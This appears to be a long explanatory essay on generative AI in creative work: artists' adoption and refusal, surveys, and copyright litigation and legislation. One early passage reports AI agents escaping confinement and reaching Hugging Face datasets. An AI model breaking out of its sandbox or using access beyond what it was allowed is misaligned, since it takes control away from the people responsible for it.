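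The marketing theory is even harder to apply to Matthew Butterick, who has no AI product to sell. He is a type designer, author and lawyer who discovered in 2022 that AI companies had trained on his work, and he now represents plaintiffs in eight of the 142 American copyright cases against such companies. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) dismisses most predictions of catastrophe as science fiction that is unhelpful for making policy. But he takes seriously the danger of alignment failure, in which an AI system doesn't do what people intend.

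In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debate to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in the 1990s about machines that suddenly surpass people. They call it a scandal that his vision still shapes discussion. This history helps explain the form that warnings about AI take, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and reached datasets hosted by the AI platform Hugging Face. Luccioni and LaCroix call this a hacking incident and complain that describing the agents as "rogue" made a corporate security failure sound like a quirk of the technology. Butterick cites AI systems that hack their way out of confinement as a danger that already exists. Both views can be right, because OpenAI was responsible for agents that were capable of getting out.

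Luccioni and LaCroix are more convincing about what companies want from the warnings. Expensive licensing rules could protect large AI companies from smaller rivals, and a government worried about foreign competitors might subsidise the large companies' power supply. Lawmakers can judge each proposal by who would pay for it and who would gain, without first deciding whether the person making it is sincere.

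### Taking AI seriously without believing the timetable

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept more of the companies' claims than Bender does. They call advanced AI "transformative" and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on how fast the technology improves. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that even a technology that transforms society can do so gradually.

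Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously. They expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously. Their essay also announces STABL, a research organisation they founded to work on this, so they too have something to promote.

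Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Someone who believes the companies expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, while a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right, but they would also ask whether researchers could test drugs faster, for example by doing some of the work in computer simulations.

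They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended ones. The evidence from 2026 fits this well. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but when Kapoor and colleagues had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected them. The gap may not last, so they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

Kapoor and colleagues would probably see some creative workers' campaigns as attempts to preserve the status quo. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preservation as a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A book illustrator could reply that she has yet to see a benefit comparable to the lives saved by safer cars, since a generated cover mainly saves a publisher money.

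The obstacles they describe also protect some people much better than others. A new drug must pass years of trials before anyone can sell it, but a publisher can use a generated cover the same day. Creative workers could therefore lose income to AI long before patients receive the cures its makers promised.

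## The case for using generative AI in creative work

Some of the people whose income generative AI puts at risk choose to use it. In September 2023 more than 70 artists signed an open letter to Senator Chuck Schumer and the US Congress, *Artists Using Generative AI Demand Seat at Table from US Congress* (2023). The letter had more than 190 signatures by the end of the month. The artists had the support of Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of free copyright licences, which published the letter. The signatories complained that lawmakers were not hearing from artists who use AI, and that critics dismissed their work as typing prompts or stealing. The letter's main argument comes from the musician Björk, who said of electronic music, "If there's no soul in the music, it's because nobody put it there."

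The signatories included Cristóbal Valenzuela and Anastasis Germanidis, two co-founders of Runway, a partner in the release of Stable Diffusion. The artist Tim Boucher, another signatory, wrote that the campaign group Fight for the Future also helped produce the letter. Opponents replied with Thought for Your Penny's *An Open Letter Against Generative AI*, which demanded that artists who refuse the technology be included in the same discussions.

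### The comparison with photography and sampling

In Creative Commons' *An Open Letter from Artists Using Generative AI*, signatory Tim Simpson calls generative AI "the photography of this century". Yavuz (2026), an artist and curator, also compares AI to photography in *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art*. The Pope had written that October of "an ontological difference, even before an aesthetic one" between art and machine output, meaning that they are different kinds of thing however similar they look. Yavuz answers that people have always made art with tools and can choose how much to control them, so someone using AI can take far more care than someone taking a careless photograph with a camera on automatic.

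Yavuz's best example is Jon Rafman, who made a body of work entirely from Google Street View screenshots. Google's cars took the pictures automatically to map streets, and Rafman found and chose them. If that is art, choosing among hundreds of generated images can be art too.

Objectors can reply that nobody needed to copy millions of paintings to build a camera. They also question how much an AI user decides. A photographer chooses where to stand and when to press the shutter, while someone who types a sentence leaves most details of the picture to the model. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the result. The argument about control is weaker against artists who edit, combine and repaint what the software produces. In *Artists Using Generative AI*, a letter submitted to the same office, many signatories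 describe their work as a craft that uses AI within a longer process.

The history of photography also supports both sides. Photography became an art, as its defenders had hoped, but it ruined the trade of miniature portrait painting. An illustrator can accept that AI images are sometimes art and still expect to lose work to them.

Musical sampling is a closer comparison, because a producer who samples needs other people's recordings. But it is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants free use, because after a New York court ruled against the rapper Biz Markie in 1991, record companies generally insisted on getting permission and paying for samples before a release.

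### Faster drafts

Adopters also value speed, especially at the beginning and end of a job. In Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), 84.8 percent of American creative professionals were positive about AI's effect on brainstorming. Among American photography professionals, 57.6 percent made substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting backgrounds, but 8.1 percent did so when setting up cameras and lights. These users give AI the tedious tasks and keep the ones they consider their craft. One creative director uses AI to test whether the team's ideas are original. The team enters the client's brief and starts again if the software produces an idea they have already had.

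There is independent evidence that image generators can increase output. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art*, examined more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing platform. They estimated that adopting image generators raised artists' productivity by 25 percent and the chance that a viewer would mark a work as a favourite by 50 percent. However, favourites do not necessarily lead to sales. The average novelty of the adopters' work also fell, although their most original ideas became more original.

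That fall in novelty supports the common objection that using AI for first drafts deprives artists of the ideas they find while making bad sketches. A designer in Adobe's interviews said of posters made with AI, "It looks good, but it doesn't feel like I spent the time".

### Access for people without training, money or physical ability

The open letter argues that AI opens up a career long limited to people with "considerable financial means, abled bodies, and the right social connections". One signatory, the author Elizabeth Ann West, said that mental and chronic health conditions had made writing nearly impossible for her. Using an early OpenAI language model, she published three books in a year and earned a living wage from writing again.

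Learning to draw well takes years of free time, which someone with two jobs or constant pain may not have. Opponents often answer that a pencil costs almost nothing, which doesn't address the lack of time. Disabled artists who resent being used as an argument for AI have a better reply. In September 2024 NaNoWriMo, an American charity that ran a yearly novel-writing challenge, said that condemning AI outright ignored issues of class and disability. Some disabled writers found this insulting because it implied that they couldn't write without a machine, and several authors left the charity's writers' board.

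West's experience is strong evidence that AI can help one writer, but it doesn't show how many disabled artists want such help. A tool trained with permission could help her just as much if it were as good and as cheap, so her experience isn't an argument against licensing either.

Being able to make pictures does not guarantee being able to earn a living from them. Adobe estimates that about 12 million American adults are training for creative work, roughly three times the number of existing creative professionals and students combined. More than half have no formal creative education, and 77 percent consider generative AI very or extremely important to their future career. If even a quarter of them entered the profession, they would face far more competition for each commission than professionals do now.

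### Learning from other artists

Adopters say that AI training resembles how artists have always learned. The open letter calls it "well known" that all artists build on earlier ideas and on the culture around them. A fantasy illustrator who grew up copying comic books owes their artists nothing when she sells her own drawing of a dragon, so it seems inconsistent to require payment when a machine learns the same way.

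Pope Leo rejects the comparison. In an address covered in PC Gamer's *Pope Leo XIV brings not peace but a sword to AI oligarchs*, he complained that great works were becoming "mere training grounds for machines". Objectors usually also point to scale, because a student becomes one more competitor after years of practice, while a model can serve millions of customers at once. A Chinese painter in the study described below said that she draws a forest from the light and air of somewhere she has been, while AI works out what a forest statistically looks like.

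The painter argues that artists add their own experience to their influences, but a person who uses AI can do that too. The objection about scale is harder to answer, because people may reasonably tolerate copying by students but not by an industry. Whether the law should treat training as learning is a separate question.

Many people who use AI don't accept the learning argument. In Adobe's survey, 70.5 percent of American creative professionals and 74.9 percent of British ones agreed that developers should not train models on artists' work without consent. JosephC, who signed the 2023 letter, also wanted respect for artists who wish to influence only other people.

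### Why surveys find both wide use and wide refusal

Adobe sells Photoshop and the image generator Firefly, so it gains if creative workers believe their colleagues have adopted AI. It also markets Firefly as trained on licensed and public-domain work, so even its finding about consent suits its business. The survey sensibly withheld the sponsor's brand from respondents, but Adobe still chose the questions and the headlines. Adobe summarizes the 84.8 percent figure as a general feeling about AI, although the question was about brainstorming. It also reports that working creatives were 85.6 percent "net-positive" about AI, while 46.2 percent of American professionals and 51.2 percent of British ones saw it as a threat to their profession.

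Adobe's evidence from job advertisements is weaker. The company counted about 10,500 American postings for creative professionals in September 2025 and 11,300 in April 2026, and the share that listed AI skills rose from 10 to 15 percent. Postings that listed AI skills therefore accounted for about 650 of the 800 added. But the first count came from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, and the second from the data firm Revelio Labs, so the change of source could explain the whole increase.

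*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) found even more enthusiasm, with 66 percent of survey respondents saying AI had increased their earnings and 80 percent expecting it to enhance creativity. The study is about commercial work such as advertising images, product videos and web pages. Its earnings figure relies on respondents' own estimates, which can't show what they would have earned without AI.

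Two surveys not backed by software companies found lower use of generative AI. In January 2024, the Society of Authors, a British union, surveyed 787 members and found that 22 percent had used it in their work. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*, by a Cambridge researcher (Collett, 2025), found that a third of 258 British novelists used it in their writing process, mostly for tasks such as looking up information.

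| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 606 professionals and 827 other creators, US and UK | 24.1% of US professionals use it in reviews with collaborators; 57.6% of US photo professionals use it to remove backgrounds |
| Society of Authors | 787 members | 12% of illustrators and 37% of translators have used it |
| Collett | 258 published novelists | 33% use it |
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists | 15% use it |

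Much of the disagreement disappears when the groups are considered separately. Adobe surveyed video editors, photographers and designers as well as illustrators, and more than half of its respondents were "creators", a category that includes hobbyists. In the Society of Authors survey, translators were three times as likely as illustrators to have used AI, although all were members of the same union answering the same questions. Recruitment also affects the results, since Jiang and colleagues found most of their respondents through an illustrator's social networks.

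The remaining problem is that "use" is ambiguous. An illustrator might ask a chatbot to polish an email, let Photoshop erase a stray lamp post and draw everything else by hand. She counts as a user if she is asked about each task in turn, but may truthfully say no if asked whether she uses generative AI in her art. None of these surveys can therefore give a single adoption rate for creative workers.

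### Five years among Chinese digital painters

Surveys also miss how people change their minds. In *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. They started with 17 painters, 11 of them professionals, and still had 14 in the last year. The group is far too small to represent Chinese painters, but the yearly interviews recorded opinions at the time instead of relying on memory.

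In 2021 many of the painters treated AI as a toy. A year later, after AI-generated pictures had filled social media, they called the results soulless and worried about their signatures and copyright. By 2024 several used AI for backgrounds, colour schemes and rough sketches to show clients. In China's game, web-comic and online-novel industries, where employers prize speed, the professionals were less free than the hobbyists to refuse to use it.

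By 2025, some artists who used AI were giving it only part of the work. One hobbyist sketches by hand, lets AI add the base colours, then corrects the result and paints the details herself, because "it's the only way I feel like the drawing is still mine." Another painter uses AI for backgrounds but never for a character's face. These practices fit the claim, made by artists who use AI, that a person can use it and still be the author.

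Five of the 14, however, reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment. One illustrator who used to finish one concept drawing a week could now produce three or four a day, but she earned roughly the same money, and clients asked for more revisions because she was fast. Six of the 14 were tired of how similar AI pictures looked. Concern about copyright and authorship lasted through all five years, even among those who had come to rely on the software.

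### Designers and the Untold rebrand

Designers tend to be more divided over generative AI than illustrators, who see it as a replacement. Illustrators sell pictures, but for designers a picture is often one part of a package that also includes a logo, typefaces and a website. Designers have long used stock photographs or commissioned art for that part, depending on the brief and the budget, so they can see AI as another source of images.

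In summer 2026 the New York agency The Working Assembly rebranded Untold, an app that uses AI to analyse spoken diary entries. Transform magazine's *Strategic rebrand positions Untold as emotionally resonant AI* (2026) describes a custom AI illustration system as the centrepiece of the rebrand. Creative Boom's *This rebrand of a voice-journalling app looks lovely* praised the painterly images but asked whether AI was the right choice. A reader, the designer Michela Bruno, asked why the agency had not hired an illustrator.

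In Creative Boom's *I questioned TWA's use of AI illustration in a branding project*, the agency's founder, Jolene Delisle, explained that the pictures had to respond to what each user said, so a fixed library would not have worked. Someone on her team made an original illustration as a reference, and the agency built an AI agent around it with rules for texture, light and composition. Delisle compared this approach to brand guidelines, which also let other people extend a designer's work. She said the agency regularly commissions illustrators and was not looking for a cheaper way to get pictures.

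This answer works well for the app, because no illustrator could paint a new picture for every diary entry. It is less convincing for the posters and subway advertisements, which used the same style but looked the same to everyone. Using a human-made reference image also leaves open what art the underlying model was trained on. The agency could have addressed part of the objection by paying an outside illustrator for the reference image and for each year the system used it.

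Some designers work for generative AI companies but are open about their misgivings. Cat How, whose studio rebranded the image generator Ideogram, said in Creative Bloq's *Cautious adoption, not blind enthusiasm* that a generative AI company was never going to be a neutral client.

The heads of design firms have practical worries too. *AI & Creativity Report 2026* (2026), from D&AD, the British organisation that runs some of the industry's best-known awards, draws on 197 founders, creative directors, lecturers and other senior people. Shutterstock Studios, part of a company that sells stock images and AI tools, sponsored it. The report found that 70 percent of agencies had not changed what they charge although AI had made the work faster, and it concluded that clients had received the gain. Clients do gain if an agency bills by the hour, or if they demand more work for the same price, as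 they did with the Chinese illustrator. Otherwise, an agency that charges a fixed fee keeps the time it saves.

D&AD also warns that AI now does the repetitive work that juniors used to learn from. It suggests rebuilding junior jobs around critique and cultural awareness. But a junior who has never struggled with a layout may find it hard to judge one, so firms that adopt AI for speed could end up short of the judgement they need to use it well.

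### The Belfast gallery row

Belfast Exposed, a photography gallery in Northern Ireland, faced the same dispute over art that nobody had commissioned. It showed work by nine Ulster University graduates from 4 June to 23 July 2026, according to Belfast Photo Festival's *Beneath The Surface* (2026). One of them, Johnny Sheridan, exhibited *Galatea*, a series of AI-generated scenes about a man's failed romance with a robot girlfriend. The series raises the question of whether AI worsens misogyny or merely reflects it.

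Photographers and artists objected that AI-generated images did not belong in a photography gallery, and campaigners demanded an apology and a boycott. The gallery's chief executive, Deirdre Robb, defended the work as satire. On 24 July, a day after the exhibition was due to close, the gallery held a public discussion with Robb, two politicians and the head of the photography course.

Sheridan said the images took "far more than pressing a button". In Digital Camera World's *It took far more than pressing a button*, a photographer who wants generative AI to disappear agrees that refining an image until it matches an idea is a form of creativity. That answers the objection that the work isn't creative, but not the complaint about how AI is trained. Sheridan could have staged the scenes with actors, but a series about the fantasies built into AI arguably gains something from being made with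 it.

Creative Bloq's *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* notes that other prominent AI exhibitions caused no such trouble. Refik Anadol's installation at the Guggenheim Bilbao used a model trained on 35 million architectural images that his studio had compiled. Visitors could at least learn where the images came from, though compiling them doesn't mean the studio had permission to use them. The setting probably mattered too, because Belfast Exposed serves photographers, who have their own work to protect. Seven months earlier, another Belfast group had banned AI art from its Christmas market to protect low-paid artists, according to The Star's *Belfast artists ban 'cannibalising' AI art at festive market* (2025).

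### Using AI under pressure

Many creative workers use AI without being persuaded by any of the arguments for it. Only a handful of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed actively chose to use image generators. One Chinese painter said in 2022 that his colleagues kept posting AI drafts in their group chat and he felt out of touch if he ignored them. By 2024 he was using AI himself, although he still thought his own drawings were better. A client asked another painter about AI in concept sketches as though everyone already used it, while the painter's team was still debating whether to.

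Employers and clients may also encourage some uses of AI and forbid others. An art director told Adobe that her team could use AI for storyboards but not to generate people in finished advertisements. A film director had two or three days to prepare a pitch, which makes AI hard to avoid even if nobody requires it. Luccioni and LaCroix describe artists as caught between using AI to survive in corporate jobs and avoiding it to keep their credibility with other artists.

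Formal requirements are still less common than this pressure suggests. Of the American job postings that Adobe examined in April 2026, 85 percent did not ask for AI skills. Rob Sheridan, an art director who signed the 2023 letter, blames employers' incentive to cut labour costs. He prefers union organising and a guaranteed income to banning the tools, which he thinks would mainly hurt small creators. His position is close to the Hollywood unions'. But most freelance designers have no contract protecting them from having to use AI, so adoption surveys include both designers who felt they had no choice and those who are glad to have the software.

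## Is training on published work a form of taking?

Even many creative workers who use generative AI object to developers training it on artists' work without consent, and campaigners often call this theft. The word doesn't fit perfectly, because an illustrator still has her paintings after a crawler copies them. If training takes something from her, it must be control over her work, a fee she should have received, or future customers.

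These losses don't always go together. Suppose a linguist trains a small model on a thousand novels to study how sentence length has changed, and publishes only a graph. She has copied the books without permission, but the novelists have lost no income or readers, and few would probably feel robbed. If a company trains on the same novels and sells a service that writes fiction, it does the same copying, but it also profits and competes with the novelists. For most objectors, then, the wrong lies largely in what the developer does with the copies. But some, such as a First Nations community that doesn't want its songs in a model, object to the linguist's kind of use too.

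Defenders of training reply that nobody had the right to stop others from learning from published work. An illustrator who put a portfolio online in 2010 knew that rivals might study it. But she was accepting competition from other people, not from image generators, which didn't exist yet. This argument from expectations is weaker for pictures posted since 2022, although an illustrator who stops showing her work will also stop finding clients.

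The legal question is narrower. Copyright owners can generally forbid copying, and developers copy works to train on them, so training infringes copyright unless an exception covers it. In the United States, developers rely on fair use.

### The four factors

The Copyright Act of 1976 tells American judges to consider four factors:

1. **Purpose and character of the use.** Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.
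2. **Nature of the copied work.** Novels and paintings get stronger protection than factual works.
3. **Amount copied.** Copying a whole work usually counts against the user.
4. **Effect on the market.** Judges consider harm to the work's value and to its actual and potential sales.

Judges weigh the four fair use factors together, without a fixed formula. The second and third, the nature of the work and the amount copied, usually favour artists and novelists but rarely decide a case. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York let Google scan entire books for a search tool, partly because users saw only snippets.

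The first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use, has mostly helped AI companies, since a model that answers questions or writes new text has a different purpose from a novel. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait of Prince that Warhol had based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph. The portrait's new style was not enough, because the foundation had licensed it to a magazine, as a photographer might license a photograph.

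Much therefore depends on the fourth factor. A model might harm the market for a book by reproducing parts of it. The author might also lose a licence fee, though this argument is circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the law requires a licence. A model might also produce so many competing books that the author's sales fall, even if none copies a sentence. Lawyers call this market dilution, and it is the harm that freelance illustrators and novelists most fear.

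### The artists' case against Stability AI

The artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in January 2023, in the first major case over image generators. In their complaint, they called Stable Diffusion a collage tool and wrongly claimed that it could reproduce any picture it was trained on. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims that October, partly because McKernan and Ortiz had not registered their copyrights.

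The artists amended their complaint, adding plaintiffs and naming Runway as a defendant. In August 2024 Orrick let the main copyright claims proceed. He found it plausible that the model contained protected works in some form. To support this claim, the artists had cited a boast by Stability AI's former chief executive about compressing a vast collection of images into a small file. A judge must assume at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so Orrick did not decide whether the theory was right or whether the training was fair use. The case had not reached trial by December 2026, almost four years after it began.

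Film studios may have an easier case. Disney and NBCUniversal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters, which copyright can protect. An illustrator known for fog and thin ink outlines has no equivalent claim to her style.

### Two judges, two days apart

Authors got answers in court sooner. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

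On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". He also allowed Anthropic to scan the books it had bought, but held that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, whatever it later did with them. The ruling did not cover Claude giving users copies of the books, because the authors had not claimed that this happened.

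Two days later, in the same federal district, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, had sued over Meta's use of pirated books to train its Llama models. Meta won, but Chhabria said that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He thought an argument based on market dilution could win, but these plaintiffs had barely made it and had offered no useful evidence for it. Even when testers tried to extract text, Llama produced no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

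| Issue | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| Is training transformative? | Yes | Yes |
| Do lost fees for training licences count as harm? | No | No |
| Does a flood of competing works count? | No | Yes, if the authors can prove it |
| How should a court treat pirated downloads? | Separately from the training | As part of the training they served |
| Who won? | Anthropic on training, the authors on the pirated library | Meta, because the authors' evidence was too weak |

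Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce "an explosion of competing works". Chhabria rejected the comparison because teaching children doesn't create a product that lets one person generate countless books in very little time. He suspected that AI-generated books would do little harm to famous authors but could keep new authors from being noticed.

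Suppose a spy novelist sells 5,000 books a year and earns $2 on each. AI-generated thrillers then fill online shops, and her sales fall to 4,000. She loses $2,000 a year, although none of the generated thrillers copies her plots or sentences. Alsup's approach would disregard that loss, while Chhabria's would count it if she had evidence that the generated books caused it. Meta could reply that leaving out her novels would hardly have changed Llama. Her lawyers would answer that courts also consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, and that developers train on the work of thousands of novelists at once.

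Chhabria has the stronger argument about scale, while Alsup's view fits better with the traditional limits of copyright, which protects authors from copying but not from competition. The law is normally meant to encourage new work, such as a thriller that copies nothing. The two judges have equal rank and neither ruling binds other courts, so a higher court will have to choose between them.

Meta's victory in *Kadrey* was also limited. The case was not a class action, so the ruling bound only the 13 authors who sued, and Chhabria left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with other people while downloading them.

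### What the Bartz settlement paid for

Alsup's ruling on the pirated library left Anthropic facing a trial over damages. American law allows between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so damages for the 482,460 works that eventually qualified could have ranged from about $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, gave Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that she rejected arguments that the sum was too small. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) quotes her calling it "meaningful relief".

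The calculation below uses figures that the novelist Courtney Milan compiled and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) published.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total settlement | $1,500,000,000 |
| Share of each of the 482,460 listed works, before fees | $3,109 |
| Lawyers' fees, expenses, administration and awards to the three named authors | $122,461,308 |
| Amount left for claimants | $1,377,538,692 |
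| Share of each of the 440,490 claimed works, after fees | $3,127 |
| Author's share if the publisher takes half | $1,564 |

The share per work is slightly higher after fees because nobody claimed about 42,000 of the listed works, and their share goes to the other claimants. The judge also cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they requested to $101.6 million.

Publishers and authors split the money equally by default if the publishing contract is still in force. An author whose rights have reverted can keep the full amount. Writer Beware calculated that the publisher Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list, could receive about $21 million. Many authors resented the publishers' share because they considered themselves the main victims.

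Most of the seven million pirated copies earned no one any money. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) explains that a book needed a standard identification number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office to qualify for payment. Duplicates didn't count, and many foreign editions had never been registered. Translators who had worked for a flat fee got nothing, and contributors to anthologies probably got nothing either.

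A novelist with 20 qualifying books would receive about $31,000 from the settlement, far more than the $4,250 in the earlier example of a training licence. But that sum is a poor guide to what a licence is worth, because it compensates for piracy and reflects the damages Anthropic risked at trial. Under Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic would have owed the authors nothing if it had bought a used copy of each novel and scanned it. Anthropic had to destroy its pirated files, but not the models it had trained. In *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026), some authors said the payment was small compared with the continuing threat from generative AI.

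About a hundred authors and publishers left the settlement to bring their own lawsuits. Three law firms appealed over fees, and one class member appealed over the excluded books and the size of the payments. The first payments were still expected in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. They cover about 70 percent of each award, and the rest will come after Anthropic pays its final instalment.

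### From Westlaw to the New York Times

The Westlaw ruling of September 2026 gave copyright owners their first appellate victory over AI training. Ross had hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos that paired legal questions with passages from court decisions. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. The lower court found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". Some law firms had switched from one service to the other.

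The two sides of the AI debate read the decision differently. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), by a lawyer at the Copyright Alliance, treats it as a warning to companies such as OpenAI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use and argues that the court misapplied "merger", the rule that wording gets no protection when there are very few ways to express an idea.

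The decision doesn't bind courts in New York or California, and it is easier to apply to some creative workers than others. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news competes with a newspaper much as Ross competed with Westlaw. It competes less directly with a novel, since hardly anyone asks a chatbot a question instead of buying a particular novel.

The largest case on generative AI combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued in September 2023 and The New York Times that December. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial. News publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If each work qualified for separate damages, the minimum of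 $750 per work would total $8.1 billion.

Both sides filed further arguments on 23 October. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises OpenAI's brief, which relied on an expert who had found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats. That rate, about one in 830,000, suggests that ChatGPT rarely copies articles in normal use. But it does not count readers who get a summary in ChatGPT's own words and never visit the newspaper's site.

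PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) describes the publishers' argument that neither training nor "retrieval-augmented generation" is fair use. In retrieval-augmented generation, the chatbot looks up documents when someone asks a question and bases its answer on them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told Stein that OpenAI's training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

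On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild among the publishers' supporters. Library associations, the image-generation company Midjourney and the Authors Alliance backed OpenAI. The actor Cate Blanchett joined a brief that took no side but argued that licences for AI training are workable, an argument that helps the publishers.

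In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which formally supports neither party, the law professor Matthew Sag (2026) attacks the theory of market dilution. Sag argues that copyright gives rights to individuals and is poorly suited to addressing speculative harm to authors as a group. Sag also denies that existing deals prove there is a general market for training licences, since some of those deals are payments for access to material or for avoiding a lawsuit. Sag accepts that some indirect substitution for an author's expression could count as harm in the right circumstances. The objection to market dilution has force, but if each author has to prove an individual loss, courts may never recognise a harm spread across thousands of them.

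The federal government has expressed two views. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that market dilution could count against AI companies. The Justice Department told Stein in September 2026 that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm". *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) explains that the department distinguished training from any infringing text a model might later produce. A Times spokesman replied that AI companies "simply need to pay fairly" (Associated Press, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). Neither agency's opinion binds Stein, who had not ruled by mid-November.

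### London and Munich

Two European courts, neither of which had a fair-use doctrine to apply, ruled within a week of each other in November 2025. In London, Getty Images had accused Stability AI of training on millions of its photographs. Getty dropped that claim during the trial because it could not show that the training happened in Britain. It also dropped its claim about copied outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them.

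Getty's remaining copyright argument was that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. On 4 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model did not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade-mark claim over the watermarks in some early images. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy.

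In Munich, the collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including the hits "Atemlos" and "Männer". Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce them almost word for word. On 11 November the court ruled that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model and that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not cover them. It also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs. OpenAI disputed the decision, which was open to appeal. GEMA won a similar case against the music generator Suno in July 2026.

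The two courts' views of the law differed less than their results. Stable Diffusion is too small to contain most of Getty's photographs, while a language model is much more likely to memorise the widely copied lyrics of a hit song. The German approach therefore helps successful songwriters more than obscure illustrators, because a model may learn from an illustrator's work without storing any recognisable picture.

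### What legislators have done

By the end of 2026, neither Britain nor Australia had changed its law to allow commercial AI training without permission. The European Union already allowed it unless the copyright owner objected.

| Place | Rule for commercial training |
|---|---|
| United States | Fair use, decided case by case |
| United Kingdom | No exception for commercial text and data mining |
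| European Union | Allowed with lawful access, unless the owner has opted out |
| Australia | No exception for text and data mining |

Britain has allowed text and data mining for non-commercial research since 2014. In 2025 the House of Lords voted repeatedly to make AI companies disclose the works they use, but the government defeated the proposal. The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act instead required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report. In the report, published in March 2026, the government gave up its preference for an opt-out but proposed no new law.

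The European exception comes from a 2019 copyright directive, which lawmakers agreed before image generators existed. Owners of online material must object in a form that machines can read. This requirement has already caused trouble for Robert Kneschke, a photographer who sued LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list of pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. He lost in Hamburg in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025.

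The EU's AI Act also requires developers to respect these objections and to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's template for the summary, developers list large data collections and the main websites they scraped, but not individual works. A translator could learn that a developer had scraped a certain website, but not whether the training data included her book.

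Australia has no general fair-use defence either. The proposals leaked in September 2026 could weaken the government's promise not to create an exception for text and data mining, but they had not become law by the end of November.

A strict national law may have little effect if developers can train elsewhere. Getty could not use British law against the copying of its images because it could not show that the copying took place in Britain. A country can instead regulate the models that companies sell there, or bargain for payment in return for letting them build data centres. With either option, companies might take their products or investment to another country.

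### What courts can and cannot decide

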